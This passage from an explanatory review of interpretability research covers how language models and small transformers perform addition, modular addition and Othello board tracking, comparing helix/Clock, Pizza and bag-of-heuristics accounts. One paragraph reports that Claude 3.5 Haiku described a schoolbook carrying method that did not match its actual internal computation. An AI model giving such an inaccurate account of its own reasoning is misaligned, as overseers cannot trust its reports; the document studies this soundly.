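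They call this the Clock algorithm, after a trigonometric method that other researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition. The strongest evidence is that, at the final position, the nine-term helix for the sum fits the activations at some layers better than 27 principal components do. The neurons' behavior is also consistent with the Clock algorithm. About 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, are enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with values from a formula made of linear and cosine terms, the model performed about 75% as well. The formula depended mainly on *a* and *b* separately in the earlier blocks and more on their sum in the later ones.

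The third stage is the actual addition, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not establish how it works. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

but they were unable to isolate this calculation. It needs products, and an ordinary neuron only adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed function. So they know which blocks turn two helices into one, but not whether those blocks rotate anything.

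The Clock account also fits Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition, less well than the other two. Llama's helix for the sum has a weaker causal effect, and the researchers think the model probably uses a modified algorithm. They suggest the cause is its gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream. This is a little surprising, because the identity requires products.

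GPT-J's mistakes don't favour either account. When it gave a wrong number, the number was ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. A failure to carry would explain answers that are ten too low, but only for sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, and the error was no more common on those sums than GPT-J's other errors were. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the fault lies in the last stage. The logits rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the correct answer score closest to it. A bag of heuristics with reliable last-digit rules and weak range rules would make the same mistakes.

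### Two pathways for 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a substitute for the model's MLP neurons from 30 million "features", artificial units that often respond to one recognisable thing. Only a few features are active at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers could then graph which features affect which others. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked the important steps by changing the features' contributions in the original model.

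For 36 + 59, the graph has two main pathways. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 59 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of last digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model doesn't need a separate step for carrying here, because any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify the sum once the last digit is known. Adding only the tens (30 + 50 = 80) would not be enough, since 75 and 85 are equally close to 80.

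Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature because it acts like an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums. It fires in some unexpected places, such as a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It also fires in citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The year of publication is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

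The model can use the result of an addition as an intermediate step as well as an answer. Given (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also activate other features that use 9 to reach 27. This reuse is evidence against the model having memorized whole sums, and it is more than one would expect from a rule that only links one type of prompt to one type of answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graph for its answer contained the same features as before, so the model's explanation is poor evidence of its method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without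 such guidance.

The graphs have their own weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. Even in these examples, the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does.

### The order in which an answer appears

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann provide a check by applying the logit lens, which involves neither helices nor artificial features, to GPT-NeoX-20B. This 44-layer EleutherAI model correctly answered 97% of their small sums and 79% of their large ones. For large sums, the provisional answer was roughly the right size by layer 28. The exact answer appeared among the likely candidates around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only in the last layer. Attention brought in the numbers, and the MLP blocks combined them. This order agrees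 with the stages in GPT-J and with the estimate followed by corrections in GPT-2-XL.

Baeumel and colleagues' interpretation of how the numbers combine is less secure. In 64% of cases, when one of the two numbers became the top prediction after some attention layer, the other never did. They therefore suggest that the model works in a "function-like" way, with one number acting as an argument that gradually transforms the other. But the logit lens only reveals information in a form that resembles an output token, so it would miss the second number if attention copied it as a set of angles. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the missing number must be present in some implicit form, and they say that a unified account of arithmetic in language models is still an open problem.

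### Whether the accounts describe one mechanism

A neuron that reads a helix can look exactly like a heuristic. If *s* is the sum, the input to such a neuron is

input = αs + Σ β_T · cos(2π(s − d_T)/T) + constant

where the symbol Σ adds up one term for each period T, and the other symbols are weights and offsets particular to the neuron. If the term for period 10 is much larger than the rest, the neuron fires for sums whose last digit is near a certain value, and Nikankin and colleagues would give it a modulo label. If αs dominates, it fires for all sums above or below some size, which is a range rule. The two pathways in Haiku divide up in the same way, with the last digit on a small circle and the rough size on the line or the largest circle.

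The best evidence for this translation is the group of 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, because each neuron's output vector writes to the circle with the same period as the neuron's activity. The model also uses these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching activations from the question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then gave either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher more than 60% of the time. The errors of 100 are consistent with a circular representation, because 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle whose period divides 100.

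The experiment also shows that finding a circle in a model's representations doesn't establish that the model computes by rotation. Llama represents the twelve months on a circle of their own but doesn't use that circle to calculate the answer, even though rotating it would be the obvious method.

The translation only partly works for range rules. Adding 100 to *s* brings every circle in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix back to the same point, so the neuron's input changes by 100α. An ordinary neuron that fires at 165 must also fire at either 65 or 265, depending on the sign of α. If the subtraction neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 is silent at both, its response can't depend on this helix alone. That neuron is in Llama, whose gated neurons can form more complicated patterns, and GPT-J, at least, represents numbers from 100 upwards differently, which is why Kantamneni and Tegmark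 stopped at 99. But nobody can assume that every range neuron depends on the same helix. The multiples-of-13 neuron in multiplication doesn't correspond to any of its circles either.

Haiku's lookup features may fill the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. Suppose an ordinary neuron adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second, and fires when the total passes a threshold. If it fires for last digits 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, those four contributions together exceed twice the threshold. The same four contributions make up 6 + 6 and 9 + 9, so it must also fire for at least one of those, although they end in 2 and 8. Such a neuron therefore can't detect "the sum ends in 5" in one step. A network could instead have some neurons detect particular pairs of digits and later ones pool all the pairs that give 5, or it could approximate the products in the cosine identity. Either method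 would produce the right point on the dial for the sum.

The schoolbook algorithm relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums, which it applies in the same way to every column. So even if the model uses a table, its method is not necessarily a bag of heuristics.

### What each side would still have to show

Supporters of the Clock need to find the step that adds the angles, in Llama as well as GPT-J. They also need to show that the circles account for most of the computation. To steer Llama's answers by moving its activations around the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. They take this as a sign that these features alone may not override the rest of the computation. A model with good circles can also lack a general procedure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) used a probe to look for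 the remainders of the two numbers and their sum at the answer position. Training improved this representation, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. A poor representation of long numbers may partly explain the collapse.

Nikankin and colleagues need to show that the neurons are not organised, and their labels could help to test this. If the neurons mostly read circular representations of numbers, the modulo labels for addition should cluster on 2, 5, 10 and other divisors of 100, and the neurons for each period should together cover the whole circle. Unrelated remainders with gaps in the coverage would be much better evidence for an unorganised bag of heuristics. The groups that Feucht and colleagues found already make a completely unorganised bag hard to believe in Llama-3.1-8B, at least for the last digit.

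Anthropic's pathways are built from features whose training favours having few active at once, which could split a smooth circle into separate segments and make a rotation look like a table. Kantamneni and Tegmark have the opposite problem, because they fitted cosines to the neurons and so described them as waves. Disabling neurons in the original model would help distinguish the two accounts. Removing a table entry for 6 and 9 should spoil only sums with those last digits, whereas removing one component of a rotation should disturb sums all around the circle.

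## Modular addition: small networks that do learn one compact algorithm

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, the modulus. The result, written (a + b) mod p, is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, hours on a clock wrap around at p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

A dial like those in the previous section, but with p marks, performs addition modulo p exactly. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on circles but couldn't isolate the step that adds the angles. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had earlier worked out almost the whole calculation in a much smaller transformer that they trained only on modular addition.

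### How the algorithm finds the answer

The network represents a number *a* by the angle 2πka/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. At k = 1, consecutive numbers sit one mark apart on the dial. At k = 2 they sit two marks apart, and so on. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Convert *a* and *b* into the cosines and sines of their angles, at a few frequencies.
2. Combine them with the identity for cos(x + y) that GPT-J may also use, and its counterpart sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The wrapping needs no extra work, since a full turn leaves an angle unchanged.
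3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) at each frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at a whole number of turns, which is where the right answer puts it.
4. Add up the scores, with some weight for each frequency, to get the logit of c.

For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the right answer is c = 2. Then a + b − c is 7, which is a whole number of turns at any frequency, so the score is always 1. For c = 3 the difference is 6, and the score at k = 1 is cos(2π · 6/7), or about 0.62. The full set of scores, with equal weights, is as follows:

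| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With only the frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores just 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With all three frequencies, its lead is 3.5, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another.

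With a larger modulus, it is harder to tell right answers from wrong ones using a single frequency. For p = 113, the modulus Nanda and colleagues used, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency k = 14, because eight steps of 14 marks make 112, one mark short of a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) show that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a clear gap between the right answer and the rest. They found that a network can also work with one frequency, but rarely does.

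### Evidence that the network uses it

The network in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment had one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its logits. For 433 of the neurons, a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity.

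The ablations are more convincing than these fits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits was only noise. The MLP neurons affect the answer through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

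No such result exists for arithmetic in language models, where every account leaves part of the computation unexplained. The small network also does well on most of the tests for an algorithm. Its method has a short description, it uses the same five frequencies for every pair of numbers, and it gives the right answers on pairs not in the training set. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies.

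The multiplication in step 2 is the least tidy part. Ordinary neurons can't multiply directly, but an attention head can, because it multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, that weight rose and fell at the same frequency as the information it multiplied, which gives the products used in the identities. Those two heads cover only frequencies 35 and 52, so the neurons must have produced the products for the other three frequencies in some other way.

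### Memorization first, the algorithm later

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) with a weight decay of 1. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. At around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. This late jump in test accuracy is called grokking.

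Once they knew the five frequencies, the researchers could look for them in copies of the network saved during training. They removed everything but the five frequencies to see how well the algorithm worked by itself. They also removed only those five and measured the loss on the training pairs, which shows how far the network still relied on memorized answers. The results divide training into three phases:

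| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | The network fitted the training pairs without the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | It came to depend on the five frequencies even for the training pairs, while its test loss stayed high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly fell |

The network had therefore largely learned the algorithm before the jump, but memorization still caused errors on new pairs. One explanation, which Barez and colleagues summarise, is that the general circuit and the memorizing one compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two.

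The researchers couldn't have used these measurements to predict the jump, since the measurements depend on frequencies learned from the finished network. The delay also depends on a shortage of data. The network generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

### Pizza: averaging the two positions

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always find this algorithm, which they named Clock. Using p = 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights they held constant. Constant attention can't multiply the two inputs together, but the network that used it still learned the task perfectly.

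The network averaged the two numbers' positions on a circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 8 and 4 all add up to 12, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the vertical line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, have their midpoints on the horizontal line. The line through the centre and the midpoint therefore gives the sum. Because the midpoint may lie on either side of the centre, each sum corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm Pizza.

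To treat opposite slices alike, the network needs something like an absolute value. Ordinary neurons can supply one easily, with one neuron firing for positive values and another for negative ones. The resulting score for answer c is approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the right answer scores about 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 at the three frequencies, instead of 1 at each. The factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 3 and 9 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 12 and 10.

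Zhong and colleagues confirmed this weakness by keeping only one circle of number vectors at a time. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. This network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. With one circle, its accuracy dropped to zero at certain distances between the numbers. The standard network had 100% accuracy with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on the distance.

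A single Pizza circle is close to a heuristic, since it works for some pairs of numbers and fails for others. The network gets its accuracy by adding the outputs of several circles. This is more orderly than a bag of heuristics because every circle follows the same formula and fails predictably, when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. Numbers that are opposite at one frequency are closer together at another, so other circles can make up for the failure.

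Other networks in the study had attention partway between constant and fully learned. They tended to use Pizza when less of the attention was learned and Clock when more of it was, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

This comparison covers only the networks whose number vectors formed nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion was strict enough that a network could fail it by mixing several frequencies in one direction. But some of the excluded networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left open how those work. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues found some version of their algorithm in all of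 their networks that generalised after training with weight decay.

### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues describe both as versions of a more general method. The neurons at each frequency narrow the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. The last-digit and remainder rules that singled out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68 work on the same principle, so at this level of description a compact algorithm is the same thing as a well-organised set of partial rules.

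Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. They found that each neuron's total input, before the activation function is applied, was approximately one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, with no product of the two. When the two waves line up, all the neurons at a given frequency receive only the sum of the two positions, which is twice Pizza's midpoint. Across hundreds of networks, those with learned attention and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable in this respect. Even the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published showed the same disc of midpoints, which accounted for more than 99% of the variation in its neurons' inputs at the frequency examined.

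This is good evidence that networks with learned attention do much less multiplication before the neurons than the Clock account requires. It would also explain how Nanda and colleagues' network worked without a multiplying head at three of its frequencies. The mathematical argument adds little because it assumes that the neurons' inputs contain no products, which already rules out Clock. The case therefore depends on the measurements. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the single-circle experiment, in which the standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance between the numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained their own networks on 90% of the pairs with very little weight decay, conditions very different from those that produced grokking.

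*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) does not adopt the unified account and still describes Clock and Pizza as two mechanistically different solutions. The disagreement is about how the network combines two angles, but both sides accept that these networks apply the same few waves to every pair of inputs.

### Compact cores that spread into copies

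Networks that learn the same algorithm can have very different weights, so Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for what they have in common. The method finds directions along which a layer's activations vary between inputs and affect the output. A group of these directions counts as a core if the network still works when only they are kept and performs at chance when they are removed.

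Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers with p = 53 on half of the 2,809 pairs, again with a weight decay of 1. All three generalised suddenly at around epoch 800, and compact cores appeared at the same time. He then fitted a matrix to describe how each core changes when the input goes up by one. At grokking, this matrix became a set of rotations, although he hadn't built rotations into the method. All three networks used rotations, but at different frequencies.

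When training continued to 20,000 epochs, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks used nearly all of the 26 available frequencies. Weight decay favours this spread, even though it is supposed to simplify a network, because it penalises the squares of the weights. If one frequency supports the right answer with a weight of 1, the penalty is 1, but if four frequencies each support it with a weight of ¼, the total penalty is 4 × (¼)², or ¼. When Schiffman turned off weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

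It is unclear how general this is. Nanda and colleagues' network used only five frequencies even after 40,000 epochs with the same weight decay. Schiffman's networks also had dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Dropout may have contributed to the cores' growth, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the cores didn't grow without weight decay.

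The growth in redundancy affects how researchers should interpret ablations. Schiffman's networks continued to need about the same number of dimensions to do the task, but the number he had to remove to break them rose sharply. Removing one arithmetic rule's neurons from Llama3-8B does moderate damage, which is consistent with a bag of heuristics but also with many copies of one algorithm.

### Why this task favours an algorithm

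Modular addition has an exact symmetry that ordinary addition lacks. Raising *a* by one moves the answer one step around the circle, wherever it starts. There are no large or small numbers and no carries, so a rule that works on one part of the circle works everywhere. A network can use this symmetry fully with a few waves, and special cases would add little.

Regularization, meaning penalties and restrictions such as weight decay and dropout, also matters a great deal. Without it, Nanda and colleagues' network memorized the training pairs and never formed the circuit. Replacing weight decay with dropout also produced grokking at two of the three strengths they tried, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. With p = 53 and 30% of the pairs, a weight decay of 1 was too weak, and the networks generalized only when they raised it to 5. They suggest that so few pairs are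 easy to memorize. With p = 401, 30% is far more pairs, and the network generalized immediately.

Schiffman also found that grokking comes sooner with a larger modulus, but he attributes this to the larger number of equivalent frequencies. A larger modulus usually brings both more frequencies and more training pairs, so an experiment has to hold one fixed to separate their effects.

Nanda and colleagues also trained their network for a very long time on very few examples, with 40,000 passes through fewer than 4,000 pairs. It generalised only after thousands of passes in which its test results barely improved. After 5,000 passes, it still appeared to have only memorised the training pairs.

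Finally, the set of inputs is small and fixed. Each number has its own token and appears in dozens of training pairs, so the network only has to fill in the gaps in a table after seeing entries from every row and column. This is much easier than handling longer or larger inputs, which the task cannot test because a network with tokens only for 0 to 112 cannot receive the number 113.

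## Othello: tracking a board with many local rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In modular addition the answer depends on only two numbers, but the legal moves in Othello depend on the whole game so far, because a disc may change colour several times after a player places it.

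In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network has eight layers and about 25 million weights. Each move, such as C5, is one token, and the network never receives the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

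Memorized games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the copy's error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02%.

### The board inside the network

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A probe with an extra layer, which can detect more complicated patterns, was wrong on 1.7%.

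Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong categories. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player who moves next ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The players alternate, so the same direction in the activations represents black after one move and white after the next. Linear probes trained on the new categories were about 99% accurate from the middle layers onwards.

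To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one disc. They then counted the errors in the network's top predictions, both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, according to the edited board. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the "mine" or "yours" vector for a square to the residual stream.

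The finding has held up well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that seven language models of different designs also learned the layout of the board. Othello-GPT seems to have just one linear copy of this layout. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the probe's directions after layer 5, and a newly trained probe then did no better than chance.

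However, an accurate board doesn't reveal how the network computes it. A program that replayed the game move by move and a collection of thousands of rough rules could produce the same board, and editing that board would change the predicted moves in the same way. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. The vectors that described the board in one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own vectors. The same format can therefore hold the results of two different update rules.

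### A rule for A4, B4 and C4

Working out which squares are empty is easy. A disc never leaves the board, so the network only needs to record which moves have been played. Attention heads in the first layer copy this information from earlier positions, and a probe placed directly after them distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy, according to Nanda and colleagues. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes a similar mechanism. This part of the computation is close to a unified procedure, since it treats all squares in much the same way.

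Ownership is harder. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* starts from one moment in one game, when the network's record of square C4 went from undecided after layer 0 to "theirs" after layer 1. (The layers are numbered 0 to 7.) Part of this change came from neuron 421 in layer 1, which applies the following rule:

*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".*

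Letters label the rows, so these squares run down the fourth column from the top edge. A move to A4 often traps discs below it, and those discs then belong to the opponent of the player who moves next. But the new disc may instead trap discs along the top row or a diagonal, and then the discs at B4 and C4 keep their colours.

The note checks the rule in 50 games. The neuron did not fire in the six games where B4 or C4 was empty, and it fired in the other 44. In 37 of those 44, both discs belonged to the player who had just moved. In the other seven, at least one did not, so the neuron pushed the network's representation of the board toward the wrong owner, and the representation was corrected only in a later layer.

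A separate neuron, in layer 0, checks whether B4 is empty. It fires when A4 comes before B4 in the list of moves, and suppresses the first neuron. Three attention heads supply the information about B4.

This rule is a narrow heuristic. A person who understood trapping would apply the same check to A5, B5 and C5, but the researchers found that the rule does not carry over to other parts of the board. It is also only one of several influences, accounting for 20–25% of the change at C4 that led to its discovery.

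The network's record of a square often switches back and forth between "mine" and "theirs" over the first few layers, as one would expect if the network were summing the outputs of many unreliable rules. But this evidence is indirect, and working out a single rule in detail can't establish that the network computes the whole board this way.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

The network must then turn the board into a set of legal moves. For example, a move to A4 is legal if A4 is empty, B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the player's own. The whole board has 1,036 such patterns, counting longer lines and other directions.

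The same research project, which ran in 2024, found many neurons in the second half of the network that detect these patterns. A typical one responds to several patterns that all make the same square legal. To measure how well a neuron does this, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the relevant positions in which it fires):

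F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised this to 90.6%.

The real coverage may be higher. Counting the possible lines gives 1,036 patterns only if it includes moves to the four central squares, which are impossible because those squares are occupied from the start. If the percentages include these 76 impossible patterns, the neurons cover about 81% of the remaining patterns at the strict threshold and 98% at the looser one.

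The researchers also ablated the pattern neurons in positions containing their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the relevant square by an average of 1.5% and changed the others by only 0.03%. In layer 7, the last, it raised the probability of the relevant square by 15%, so those neurons suppress legal moves. This suppression may help because the training games choose among legal moves at random, so the best prediction gives them all the same probability. Without it, a square that is legal along three lines might score higher than a square that is legal along one.

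However, a drop of 1.5% is small. Singh and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier project, designed a more demanding test. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron fires. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then chose two patterns that make the same square legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and ablated all the neurons that, according to their trees, responded to the first.

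Outside the central sixteen squares, this reduced the square's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where only the first pattern was present, compared with 8% where only the second was present. The trees therefore identify neurons that matter for particular patterns. But in about two thirds of the positions with only the first pattern, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their analysis is missing other mechanisms.

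Some of the gap may arise because the trees can test only four conditions in a row, while a pattern with three trapped discs has five. Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which may explain some of the gap too. By then, few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so simple cues may be enough. The network still uses its internal board late in the game, since edits to it still change the predicted moves. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which could help because corner squares, for instance, are never legal in the first few moves.

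A move to an empty square is legal exactly when at least one of the patterns is present, so a complete and accurate set of pattern neurons would be an exact method rather than a bag of heuristics, however many neurons it contained. The forty separate rules that check a string of up to forty brackets are exact in the same way. The first half of the network provides stronger evidence for heuristics, because the rule for A4 there is wrong in 7 of the 44 games in which it applies.

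### Sixty moves and eight layers

The 2024 project's researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT has learned only a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out a succinct algorithm alongside the rules they had found.

Others replied that the transformer may have too few layers to run the obvious algorithm, which is to update the board after every move, as a human player does. Each update depends on the one before, and a game can last 60 moves, so this takes up to 60 sequential steps. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about 60 layers to work this way, and Othello-GPT has eight.

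The network can't build each board from the finished board before it, because it processes every move through the same layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Suppose the network finishes the board for move 29 in layer 5. Layer 6 is the first layer that can use this board, but the network should have finished the board for move 30 in layer 5 too. It must therefore rely on partial results from earlier moves, and a rule that is usually right is a natural way to produce usable results that early.

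A large number of neurons is also weak evidence that the network lacks an algorithm. A program that checks every square in a loop needs only one copy of the check, but a network that examines all the squares at once needs a copy for each. In fast electronic circuits for addition, likewise, each gate performs a trivial logical operation, and the method is visible only in how the gates are arranged. A better test is whether a short description could generate all the rules. The legal-move patterns pass easily, because they are one pattern repeated for every square, direction and length. The rule for A4 fails if, as the researchers found, it has no counterparts elsewhere.

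As this objection suggests, the Othello results seem to be weak evidence that training prefers heuristics to algorithms, because the most natural algorithm was never available. But the objection doesn't prove that no compact method fits into eight layers. A disc always belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it, so a network could roughly estimate which discs each move flipped, use this to improve its estimate of the board, and then use the better board to improve its estimate of the flips.

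Nanda and colleagues found that the network also records which discs the latest move flipped. A probe for these discs had an F1 score of 0.75 at the first layer they tested and about 0.97 in the later ones. When they subtracted the "flipped" vector for a disc, the predicted moves changed to fit a board on which that disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction.

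According to Singh and colleagues' summary, Jim Maar's 2025 post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* identified "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board, and that don't consist of rules in single neurons. This is some evidence against the idea that a bag of single-neuron rules computes the board, but it isn't decisive, because the two mechanisms can coexist and the rule for A4 explained only part of the change at C4.

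### Testing whether predictions fit a coherent world

Researchers can also test whether a network's predictions are consistent with a single underlying world without looking inside the network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this for tasks that can be described by a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. In Othello, a state is a position on the board.

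They argue that a low rate of illegal predictions is poor evidence of a coherent model. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picked columns at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions while keeping no record of the board.

The researchers' two tests examine longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal in one state but not the other.

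They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, such as "north" or "east". The journeys followed the shortest route, the shortest route with some random variation in street lengths, or a random walk. A perfect model would score 1 in the last two columns of the table.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersections a probe could identify | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
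|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variation | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But when the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. For the model trained on random walks, 74% of routes were valid even when three quarters of the turns were replaced.

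Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers over other streets. Random mistakes don't explain this, since routes from the real map with errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate drawing. Varied training data may still help, since the model trained on the most varied journeys was the most coherent and robust of those compared.

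The same was true in Othello. The model trained on random games did well on both tests and continued to play legally after forced detours. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games did badly on both tests and failed immediately after detours. Some of this difference is expected, because experts avoid many legal moves and the tests treat a move with a very low probability as forbidden. But this is a less convincing explanation for the compression failures, because a good model of expert play should also give the same predictions whenever the board is the same.

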